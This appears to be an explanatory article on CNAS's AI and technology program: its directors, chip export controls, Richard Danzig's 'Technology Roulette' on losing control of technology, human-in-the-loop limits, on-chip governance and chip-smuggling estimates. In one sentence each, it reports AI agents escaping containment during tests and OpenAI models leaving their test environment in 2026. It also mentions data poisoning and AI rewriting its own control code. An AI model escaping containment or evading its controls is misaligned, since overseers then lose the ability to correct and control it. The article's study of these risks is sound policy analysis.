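# AI work at the Center for a New American Security beyond Paul Scharre: the people and their main proposals

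## The program and the people who have directed it

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies defense and foreign policy. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded it in 2007. Its researchers, many of whom come from government, write reports, testify to Congress and hold public events. Several of its research programs deal with AI, but the Technology and National Security Program does most of the work. In *Technology & National Security*, the program describes its purpose as helping policymakers "responsibly win and manage the great power competition with China" in AI, biotechnology, quantum computing and digital infrastructure.

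CNAS takes no institutional positions, and its reports express the views of their authors. On December 1, 2026, 22 of the 33 people on the program's roster were adjuncts, affiliated experts who usually have a main job elsewhere.

Paul Scharre, the program's best-known author on AI, became director in July 2017. He was still director in 2018, when CNAS published Richard Danzig's "Technology Roulette", on technologies that their makers lose control of. CNAS named Martijn Rasser director on June 28, 2021. Rasser had joined CNAS in 2019 after working as a senior intelligence officer at the CIA, and then as chief of staff at an investment research firm and director of analysis at an AI start-up, according to CNAS's *Martijn Rasser Named Director of the Technology and National Security Program* (2021).

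Rasser left in spring 2023. DIGITIMES (2023) still identified him as a CNAS director in an article that CNAS posted on March 24. On April 13 he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2023) as managing director of Datenna, a company that gathers open-source intelligence on Chinese technology. He has since become vice president for technology leadership at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington group that works on technology competition. SCSP's *Who We Are* lists Flournoy among its advisers. CNAS named Vivek Chilukuri as Rasser's successor on October 18, 2023.

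### Rasser: spending, alliances and chip controls

Rasser had published most of his agenda before he became director. In CNAS's *The American AI Century* (2019), he, Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen proposed a national AI strategy with 25 recommendations. The most expensive was to raise federal spending on AI research and development to $25 billion a year by fiscal year 2025. They put unclassified defense spending on AI research at about $4 billion for 2020 and the White House's request for civilian AI research at nearly $1 billion, so the proposal meant roughly a fivefold increase in five years.

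The three authors also recommended raising the cap on H-1B visas, which admit skilled temporary workers, and removing it for holders of advanced degrees. They proposed a new visa for foreign students who committed to working in the open U.S. labor market for ten years, with no employer sponsor needed. They also asked for cheaper computing for universities and start-ups, incentives for domestic chip factories, and export controls on the machines that make chips. They argued that those controls had to be multilateral because Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Netherlands also make such machines.

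Their evidence that the United States was slipping is mixed. The American share of global research and development in all fields fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2016. But five American technology companies spent $80.5 billion on research and development in 2018, compared with $9.1 billion at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and China published no complete figures for its government's spending on AI. Their better argument for public money concerned basic research, which is funded mainly by the federal government and had earlier helped produce the transistor and the internet.

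CNAS's *Common Code* (2020), which Rasser and Riikonen wrote with Monika Bochert and researchers from German and Japanese institutes, proposed an alliance of technology-leading democracies. The core members would be Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union without a vote. India might join later. The alliance would have no treaty and would act by consensus, with one vote per member. Heads of state would meet once a year and senior officials every quarter. Its first tasks would be to diversify supply chains, align export controls on chipmaking equipment, finance secure digital infrastructure in developing countries and defend international standards bodies against bloc voting.

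Requiring consensus protects small members but lets any member block a decision. This is a serious weakness for chip controls, because a single country with a strong equipment industry can undercut everyone else. The core list also leaves out Taiwan, home of TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker. No such alliance existed at the first big test in October 2022, when the United States imposed chip controls alone.

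*Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI models. Most of it comes from specialized chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs) such as those Nvidia designs. An *export control* requires sellers to get a government license before sending a listed item to certain countries or buyers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that sellers may supply only with a license.

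On October 7, 2022, BIS announced controls on China that Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, broke into five parts. (Kevin Wolf is a lawyer who had earlier run export administration at the Commerce Department.)

1. Nobody could supply leading-edge GPUs, or electronics containing them, to China without a license, and BIS would presume to refuse one. The ban reached foreign-made chips through the *foreign direct product rule*, which extends U.S. jurisdiction to items made with American technology, software or equipment. Every chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule covered every such GPU in the world.
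2. American companies could no longer ship certain machines for making advanced logic chips.
3. U.S. citizens and companies could no longer service advanced chip production lines in China.
4. American parts and technology could not go to China for building chipmaking equipment there.
5. Foreign-made items that depended on American technology could not go to Chinese supercomputers, or to 28 companies that had supported the Chinese military's high-performance computing.

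The first part mattered most for AI developers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* said at the time that the policy stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China.

Twenty days after the announcement, Under Secretary of Commerce Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, discussed the rule with Rasser in public. The transcript, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), begins with Estevez recalling that he telephoned Rasser before taking the job because of an article in which Rasser called BIS the most important agency nobody had heard of. The call is slight evidence of Rasser's influence, but nothing in the conversation suggests that CNAS shaped the rule.

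Rasser pressed Estevez on what it would take for the Netherlands and Japan to follow, and how long American companies could wait before they lost business to foreign rivals. Estevez replied that only American firms made the eleven or so types of machine on the list. He said Tokyo Electron of Japan or ASML of the Netherlands could eventually develop substitutes, but he expected a deal before then. At the end, Rasser asked why the United States had not negotiated for longer to avoid acting alone. Estevez said that the rule was ready and that going first was a "down payment" that showed allies the United States would bear costs too.

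Scharre also asked whether the performance threshold for banned chips would rise as technology advanced, and Estevez said he expected it to stay the same. A fixed threshold covers more of the market every year as ordinary chips improve. Estevez acknowledged that he had one export control officer in Beijing, backed by about 200 agents, other agencies and allied governments. That is a small presence for checking where exported chips end up, which is relevant to the proposals for tracking them.

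Estevez's forecast about allies proved correct. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict China's access to materials for making advanced chips (Fortune, 2023).

Rasser and Wolf thought the administration had broadly got the scope, scale and timing right. Their opponents argued that the United States should have waited, because the compute needed for the largest AI training runs was doubling about every ten months and American leverage would grow with it. Rasser and Wolf answered that nobody could forecast China's progress well enough to choose a better moment, and that researchers might find methods that needed less data and compute. Their second point now looks weak. In a study in CNAS's *Reports*, James Sanders, Janet Egan and Rory Madigan described chip production in 2026 as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing.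 Compute became scarcer and more valuable, as the advocates of waiting had expected. Waiting might still have failed, though, since China could have used the time to stockpile chips and machines.

Rasser and Wolf also noticed that the controls covered shipments of chips but still let Chinese companies rent advanced computing from data centers abroad. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on this practice, which it described in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Under the rule's main test, as summarized in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a license requirement now applies to advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters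 or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo.

### Chilukuri: competing for other countries' business

Chilukuri came to CNAS from the office of Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, where he had been legislative director, chief speechwriter and senior adviser on technology. Before that he worked at the State Department. CNAS (2023) credited him with helping to draft bills on American technological competitiveness and on the governance of AI and digital platforms.

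The program has described its work more narrowly since 2023. *Paul Scharre Named Director of CNAS Technology and National Security Program* (Urwitz 2017) gave the program's subject as the implications of AI, autonomy and other emerging technologies for national security. The 2023 announcement of Chilukuri's appointment had a similar list, with "digital freedom" added, and did not mention China. By December 2026 the program's stated purpose was competition with China. Such descriptions are written partly for donors and visitors, but the titles of recent reports are consistent with the change.

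Chilukuri studies this competition from the buyer's side. His CNAS staff biography lists U.S.-China competition in emerging markets among his main subjects and includes "Countering the Digital Silk Road", which he wrote with Ruby Scanlon. The Digital Silk Road is China's drive to supply and finance other countries' telecommunications networks, data centers and related systems. "Common Code" had already proposed that democracies pool money for an alternative.

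AI has made the customers more demanding. Many governments now want "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to develop, run and regulate AI on their own terms. In 2026 Scanlon and Chilukuri argued that the American AI Exports Program, a federal effort to sell American AI abroad, would fail to win these governments over if Washington insisted on its own definition of sovereignty. Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026) summarizes the four commitments they wanted the United States to make:

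- **Security:** protect sensitive data with techniques such as confidential computing, which shields data even while a machine is processing it.
- **Resilience:** build infrastructure that can withstand disruption, without forcing everything to sit inside one country's borders.
- **Openness:** offer carefully evaluated open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves.
- **Partnership:** work with credible local companies, so that the buyer is more than a passive consumer.

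This is a sensible reading of what buyers want, but it is hard to reconcile with export controls. The November 2026 rule also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would divert them. Qualifying customers headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian company can, which is close to what advocates of sovereign AI object to. Better encryption and friendlier partnerships would not remove the American company's advantage.

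Chilukuri has also stayed involved in congressional politics. In late 2026 he backed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as a compromise on AI and energy that both parties could accept, though he called it "no silver bullet".

### The researchers

Janet Egan has done the most to make compute a central subject of the program. She came from the Australian government, where she was a director in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and the first director of policy in the Office of Supply Chain Resilience, according to CNAS's *Janet Egan*. She mainly studies how control over computing resources can help govern advanced AI. She was deputy director of the program by November 2025, when *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) discussed managing AI risks in ways that support American leadership. She still held that title in July 2026 but had become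 an adjunct senior fellow by December 1.

Tim Fist is also an adjunct. His main post has been at the Institute for Progress, a Washington science and innovation policy think tank. His CNAS work concerns chip smuggling and security features built into chips. Bill Drexel was a fellow in the program and wrote on AI catastrophes. In 2025 he joined Chilukuri, Egan, Scharre and others in a submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He was no longer on the roster in December 2026.

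Caleb Withers, now an AI policy researcher, has written with Fist on governing chips, with Drexel on catastrophic risk and with Egan on preparing for AI emergencies. These collaborations help explain why ideas about hardware and accidents appear in the same CNAS reports.

Several newer people also work on AI. Daniel Remler, a senior fellow, wrote "Red Lines", on the threat that advanced Chinese AI systems pose to U.S. security. He and Ben Hayum, an AI policy researcher, wrote "Adversarial Distillation", about Chinese developers who train their models on the outputs of American ones. Hayum also wrote a 2026 report on AI agents that escaped containment during tests. Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow, published an analysis of the remote access rule within weeks of its release. Elika Somani is a fellow, and Maria Dooling is an associate fellow for "AI Security and Stability".

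### The AI Safety and Stability Project, funding and independence

Much of the research on risk came from the AI Safety and Stability Project, a multiyear effort shared by several CNAS programs. It covers catastrophic AI failures, the testing of military AI, compute governance (using control over chips and data centers to set rules for AI or check compliance with them), and how China and Russia make decisions about AI. The project was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for a large share of the world's research on AI risk and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

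Other donors have supported other parts of the work. MERICS's *Addressing the China Challenge to Democratic Technology Policy* names Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as a supporter of the project behind "Common Code". Schmidt also founded SCSP, where Rasser now works. The Quadrivium Foundation paid for research on digital freedom. CNAS's *Democracy by Design*, a 2020 report from that series, thanks the foundation and attributes the report's views to the author alone, as is usual at CNAS. The center accepts money from foundations, companies and governments, and says it keeps sole editorial control over what it publishes.

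The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on the U.S. government, challenged that assurance in a 2021 report on conflicts of interest at CNAS. It argued that CNAS authors had recommended policies that could benefit the center's donors, including military contractors, without always disclosing the connection. The report focused mainly on defense spending. The AI program has a different potential conflict because one of its adjunct senior fellows, Michael Sellitto, is head of global affairs at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The program publishes on chip controls, the copying of American models and failures of AI agents, including Anthropic's own, and the company has a commercial stake in all three. CNAS lists Sellitto's employer beside his name, but this doesn't show whether the connection has affected any of the program's recommendations.

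## Richard Danzig's "Technology Roulette" of 2018

Richard Danzig, who was Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, wrote "Technology Roulette" as an outside author rather than a member of the program's staff. He had earlier chaired CNAS's board, succeeding former defense secretary William Perry, as Inside Defense reported, and his CNAS biography, *Richard J. Danzig*, lists him as an adjunct senior fellow. In recent years he has mainly been a consultant to the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which he warned in the report.

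CNAS published "Technology Roulette" on May 30, 2018, and Paul Scharre hosted the launch on June 4. The announced panelists were James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Valerie Browning of DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the military; and Jeff Alstott of IARPA, which funds such research for the intelligence agencies.

### The argument

Danzig wrote in the executive summary of *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018) that "superiority is not synonymous with security", though he did not object to the military's pursuit of technological superiority. He expected the national security establishment to lose control of its creations a number of times, meaning that a technology would do harm that its makers or operators did not intend and could not prevent in time.

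The prediction rests on four properties of AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. They are complex, so nobody can foresee how all the parts will behave together. They are opaque, so users often cannot see why a system acted as it did. They are novel, so operators have little experience of how they fail. They also interact with other systems, including an enemy's.

Danzig expected accidents, emergent effects and sabotage to follow. An *accident* is a failure in ordinary use or testing, such as a nuclear test that is far more powerful than its designers calculated. An *emergent effect* arises when several systems interact, even if each works as planned. Danzig's example, in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, was the start of World War I. Railroads, telegraphs and mass mobilization let armies deploy so fast that governments felt pressed to strike before the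 other side was ready. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, his generals said no because changing the plan would throw the army into chaos. *Sabotage* occurs when an enemy deliberately breaks into a system or corrupts it. An enemy could corrupt an AI system by "data poisoning", which means giving it misleading examples to learn from.

The threat of military retaliation can deter a government from attacking, but it cannot deter a coding error. Danzig wrote that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". Sabotage doesn't fit this distinction well, since a saboteur is malevolent and might fear retaliation, at least if he expects to be caught.

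Rivals also copy what the United States invents. Danzig cited the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft, and he expected many of those who acquired the technology to have lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. Each American advance therefore spreads dangerous technology and creates more chances for systems to interact badly, so he thought success in the race would raise the risk of losing control.

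Danzig did not think anyone could reliably estimate the size of that risk. A carmaker can test a self-driving car on public roads, but a military cannot rehearse what an enemy will do, because the enemy is trying to surprise it. He also saw no way to stop the risk from growing.

One of his lessons came from "Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit", his 2014 CNAS report on America's dependence on digital systems. He argued that the features that make these systems powerful also make their users less secure. For example, networks that help people collaborate also give intruders more ways in, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*. By 2018 he thought digital insecurity showed that regaining control of a technology is extremely costly, and perhaps impossible, once people depend on it.

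### The nuclear case

The 1954 Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll was the largest explosion the United States ever set off. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout contaminated more than 600 people. In 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which detonated. No enemy caused either accident. The Bikini designers were among the world's most capable physicists, and Danzig told Breaking Defense that he avoided the word "stupidity" because people who make such mistakes are often quite smart.

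The government also made it hard to learn from its accidents. The engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for weapon safety, worked at a distance from the Air Force personnel who handled the bombs, and after a while the Air Force no longer told them about every accident. Engineers cannot estimate how often accidents happen if they do not hear about them, so this history supports Danzig's doubts about measuring the risk.

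Danzig took the control of nuclear weapons as his model for controlling newer technologies. Governments protected nuclear weapons with physical safeguards and later added treaties, hotlines and inspections. He expected AI to be harder to contain because, unlike a warhead, it can copy itself, rewrite its own controlling code and be used to decide whether to launch a weapon.

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), the engineer Nancy Leveson argued that the United States had avoided catastrophe through conservative engineering, including keeping software out of critical functions in nuclear command and control. On her account, a military can refuse complexity where failure would be worst, and loss of control is easier to avoid than Danzig suggested. Her remedy is harder to apply to AI because AI is itself software.

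### The human in the loop

Pentagon officials often answer such worries by promising to keep a human "in the loop", so that a person makes the final decision to use lethal force. Danzig thought this offered little protection and would offer less over time.

His main reason was that the person depends on the machine for the facts. Napoleon could see the battlefield at Waterloo, but a ship's captain today looks at a screen on which computers have combined data from radar, sonar and satellites. If a security system wrongly identified Russia as the source of a North Korean attack on the American power grid, a human would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering the wrong country.

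Danzig also argues that a missile defense system may have to fire before anyone can check its reasoning, and that people judge badly under stress. He expects people to become less able to catch the machines' errors as the machines improve.

Breaking Defense used the Patriot air defense system's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate the problem. A Patriot computer identified a British jet as hostile, the operator did not override it in time, and both crew members died. The Army then ordered its Patriot batteries out of automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and accidentally switched automatic mode back on, and its missile killed a U.S. Navy pilot. The second incident is more troubling because it came after the Army had tried to give its operators more control.

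Later research supports Danzig's account of the problem but is more hopeful about solving it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system even when other information contradicts it. It draws on Tesla's Autopilot, incidents at Boeing and Airbus, and Army and Navy air defense, and concludes that organizations can reduce the bias through training, design and procedures. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that a political declaration on military AI and draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons also address the problem.

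The famous counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. A 2017 Stanley Center article uses his case to show the value of human judgment, while accepting that a person only notionally in the loop is not enough. Petrov had reason to doubt the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than a handful of missiles. Human control is most valuable when the person has such evidence from outside the machine and enough time to weigh it, but Danzig argued that modern weapons tend to remove both.

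Danzig saw the human as a weak check and wanted designers to build safeguards into the machine from the start. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* shares his view of the human check but argues for more autonomy where speed decides the outcome, since an adversary may let its machines act alone.

### The recommendations

CNAS announced five recommendations, which the executive summary gives without numbers. The summary and the interview contain these proposals:

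1. **Plan for accidents.** The military should assume that they will happen, and shift some of the effort it spends preparing for hostile acts to preparing for inadvertent ones.
2. **Design for failure and recovery.** Engineers should limit the damage a failing system can do and make it easier to restore. One method is a built-in off switch. The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, set it to shut down after a certain time.
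3. **Test for error.** Developers should make wide use of red teams, outsiders who look for weaknesses that the designers have missed.
4. **Expect theft and copying.** The report reproduces a checklist that IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, used before starting new programs. It asks how long a major rival or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret developing it if it leaked. It also asks how foreign intelligence might misread the program, whether defenses could come first, and what would make the technology harder to copy.
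5. **Work with opponents.** The United States and its rivals should agree on systems for reporting accidents, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

The checklist is the easiest of these to adopt, because one agency can use it without a new law or another country's consent. In The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk High Payoff Research*, an IARPA official described asking program managers the question about regret. But the checklist does not specify which answers should stop a program. Cooperation with opponents is the hardest proposal to adopt, but Danzig's argument depends on it most, because no American design standard controls how carefully another country runs its own copy of a technology.

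### How much of the argument holds

The historical cases show that capable organizations lose control of new technology, but not that the losses must grow as technology advances. A collection of failures cannot show that the rate of failure is rising, and Danzig himself held that nobody could estimate the risk reliably.

Aviation, one of Danzig's three areas of evidence, partly undercuts his pessimism. On Air France Flight 447, a minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot, and the junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. All 228 people on board died. Yet commercial flying became much safer as aircraft became more automated. Airlines have advantages that militaries lack, because they fly the same routes every day, share accident findings across borders and don't have an enemy trying to shoot them down. Their safety record is a good argument for Danzig's reporting systems.

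Scholars of military accidents have long disagreed about whether serious accidents can be prevented. According to *normal accident theory*, serious failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. According to *high-reliability theory*, well-run organizations can operate dangerous technology with very few accidents through training, backup systems and a culture of reporting mistakes. Aircraft carriers are the usual example of this. Danzig's view is much closer to normal accident theory.

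Ding (2024) proposed a third explanation in *Machine Failing*, that software decisions made long before a battle set operators up to fail. His cases include the Patriot shootings, the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the USS McCain's collision in 2017. He blamed senior procurement officials and contractors for much of the risk. Ding's argument strengthens Danzig's case for better design but weakens Danzig's claim that there is no apparent way to keep the risk from increasing, because officials can change how they buy software.

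Danzig's claim that technology spreads quickly also doesn't hold in every case. He observed that there are nine nuclear powers today, though many experts in the 1960s expected dozens. He credited arms control for this, but the low number also means that determined governments can slow the spread of a technology.

Even if every step of Danzig's argument is correct, a country might not be safer without a lead, because a government that slows down is still exposed to other countries' accidents. Preserving a U.S. lead through chip controls might reduce that danger if it keeps AI from less careful owners, but it could not prevent American failures such as the 2026 incident in which OpenAI models left their test environment.

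*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes Danzig's argument further than he did, calling a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, an extreme case of "technology roulette". Governments would join such a race because they expected the winner to gain a decisive military advantage. But a system able to overwhelm the world's militaries would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control, and racing would draw money away from research on control. The paper takes no position on how likely this is. Its reasoning is persuasive for a technology that powerful but applies much less to a better drone or radar.

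*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the belief that AI superiority brings security at all, and names a more recent CNAS report among those promoting it. According to the paper, that report argued that the first country to lead in AI would gain compounding advantages that others could not overcome. Danzig's position is between the two, since he thinks a lead is worth having but brings dangers that more superiority will not remove.

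### Cooperating with rivals during a race

Danzig cites the Cold War as a precedent for cooperation, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits and opened hotlines while building weapons against each other. Critics doubt that this precedent applies to AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI is a support function, whereas a nuclear weapon is a physical object whose power a test can demonstrate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. A treaty that capped AI capability would therefore be very hard to verify.

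Governments could carry out much of what Danzig proposed without counting each other's systems or knowing whose models are better. For example, two governments can open a hotline or agree on how to warn each other about a runaway computer virus. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That shows rivals can agree on a safeguard during a race, although they chose the one Danzig trusted least. Reporting accidents is harder for rivals, because an honest report reveals to an opponent where a system is weak.

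Danzig's later advice makes this kind of trust harder to build. In a July 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he urged the Pentagon to move much faster on AI that can find and repair flaws in software. He said the first country to do so would gain a "significant but perishable" advantage. Repairing American systems before anyone attacks them fits his 2018 argument well. But he also saw a huge advantage in planting hidden means of attack in opponents' software to deter them. A government that discovered such code would have little reason to share accident reports with the country that put it there, and might mistake it for preparation for war. The IARPA checklist he reproduced in 2018 covers this danger.

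## Tracking and limiting exported AI chips

Danzig expected rivals to acquire whatever the United States invented. Tim Fist and several co-authors looked for ways to slow rivals' acquisition of advanced AI chips. They began with the problem that neither the seller nor BIS reliably knows who holds a chip after export. In CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri attributed two faults in the export controls to this lack of information.

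One problem is that the controls are too broad. BIS cannot tell a harmless user from a military laboratory, so it requires licenses for all chips above a certain performance. This burdens ordinary customers and gives foreign companies a reason to design products without American parts. The burden grows over time because better chips and algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less hardware, so BIS has to control more products.

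The controls are also easy to evade. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, but anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators may need years to expose it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes a case that journalists at The Information uncovered. A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then its most advanced, for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data center to fool any Nvidia inspectors. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

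### Security features inside the chip

Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers proposed in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that chipmakers build features into data center AI chips that help verify or limit how the chips are used. They called this "on-chip governance", and the later paper calls the features *hardware-enabled mechanisms*.

The core of the design is a *security module*, a small dedicated processor on the chip. It checks that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, is genuine and up to date, and stops the chip from working if it isn't. This prevents an owner from continuing to use old firmware with a known flaw.

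*Remote attestation* lets a chip's user prove facts about the chip to an outsider. A sealed-off part of the processor produces a signed statement that the user cannot alter, and the outsider checks the signature. A developer could use it to prove how much computation a training run used without revealing the code or the data.

An *operating license* is a digital key that a chip needs to run. The manufacturer or a regulator renews it from time to time. If BIS learned that smugglers had taken a batch of chips, the issuer could refuse to renew those chips' licenses. In the December 2024 version, the chip uses up its license as it performs operations and slows down or stops when the license runs out.

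The later paper also proposed limits on the connections between chips. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If chips could communicate at high speed only within small groups, a buyer could still use them for smaller jobs but could not join them into a large training cluster. The exporter could adjust the limit as training methods changed.

Much of this technology is already in commercial use. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorized software off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But Aarne, Fist and Withers acknowledged that chipmakers don't usually design commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. They estimated that achieving adequate hardware security could take leading firms as little as 18 months or as long as four years.

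That caveat is serious because a smuggler or a Chinese laboratory would have physical access to the chips and plenty of time. The January 2024 CNAS report suggested starting with chips that show visible signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors could occasionally look at them. But according to Grunewald and Fist, Chinese law and a bilateral agreement prevent BIS from investigating inside China. Chips there would have to resist tampering without inspections to back them up, which is harder to engineer.

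### Location verification

Location verification is much cheaper because chipmakers could add it to existing chips through a firmware update. It uses the travel time of a signal to show how far a chip can be from a known server:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a short message, or "ping".
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The server measures the round trip and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

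If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from a server to a chip and back, it had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and no signal travels faster than light, so the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers from the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China or on Hainan island, which is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore at its closest point.

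Network delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A smuggler cannot speed up a reply, so the method is hard to cheat unless somebody extracts the secret key and answers from a computer near the server. However, a slow connection can make an honest owner fail the test. Signals in optical fiber travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take the straightest route, so servers have to be fairly close to the chips. Hanoi is difficult because it is only about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, and a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about a millisecond.

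The December 2024 CNAS paper cites an estimate that a software-only version of location verification would cost less than $1 million to develop. BIS could use it to learn which chips had stopped reporting and who had bought them, which is far more than it knows now. But a smuggled chip would still work after it stopped answering pings. Only an operating license would make it useless to the smuggler, and that again depends on tamper-resistant hardware. Location verification also cannot show who is using a chip over the internet.

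### The "back door" objection

Critics of such features argue that any way for an outsider to check or disable a chip is a *back door*, a hidden entrance that hackers or a hostile government could also use. Foreign customers might then buy chips elsewhere. One precedent is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency promoted. It was supposed to improve security but contained a built-in way for officials to read private data.

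Both CNAS papers reject the comparison. They call for the user to know about every feature and choose what to prove, with no secret monitoring. They also say that offline licensing need not let anyone switch off a chip at will, and that creating a license could require several governments and companies to agree.

This is a good answer for location verification, which reveals only a rough distance and gives nobody access to the user's data. It is less convincing for operating licenses. If Washington or Nvidia declines to renew a license, a foreign hospital or bank loses the use of its chips, much as it would with an off switch, but after some delay. Sharing control over renewal would reduce the danger, but a buyer would still have to trust the people who shared that control.

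### How many chips reached China

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year, within a range of 1 to 40 percent. These figures come from a model that extrapolates from known cases, not from a count of seized or documented chips.

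The model simulates two smuggling routes many times. In the first, shell companies buy chips from resellers in fairly small quantities and send them to vendors in China. Reporters had found about 70 vendors advertising banned Nvidia chips and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

On the second route, real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy large quantities of chips directly and send some of the chips on. The model allows for one to ten such companies, each ordering between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that smugglers used only the first route on a large scale, a 20 percent chance that they used both, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

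The result depends heavily on how much each vendor sells. News reports implied an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 14,000 for 70 vendors. Grunewald and Fist allowed for much higher sales because some reported orders ran into the thousands and larger operations might have escaped notice. That assumption is reasonable and accounts for most of the difference between 14,000 and 140,000, but they acknowledged that they had studied how smuggling could succeed more than how it could fail. Their statement that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips is too confident, since under their model that figure is only more likely than not.

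They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips on average and those selling cards about 400. If those averages held for all 132 listings, the total would be about 100,000 chips. The listings are good evidence that a market existed, but the total is a poor estimate of its size because some listings were probably fake and several brokers may have been advertising the same goods.

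In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. After journalists reported much larger deals, they raised their median estimate to about 11 times that number. Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the size of the first forecast's error is unknown.

### Nvidia and the Megaspeed investigation

Nvidia used to say it had found no evidence that its chips were being diverted to China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. This was his first such acknowledgment, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public. Huang denied lying and said he believed Nvidia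 had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

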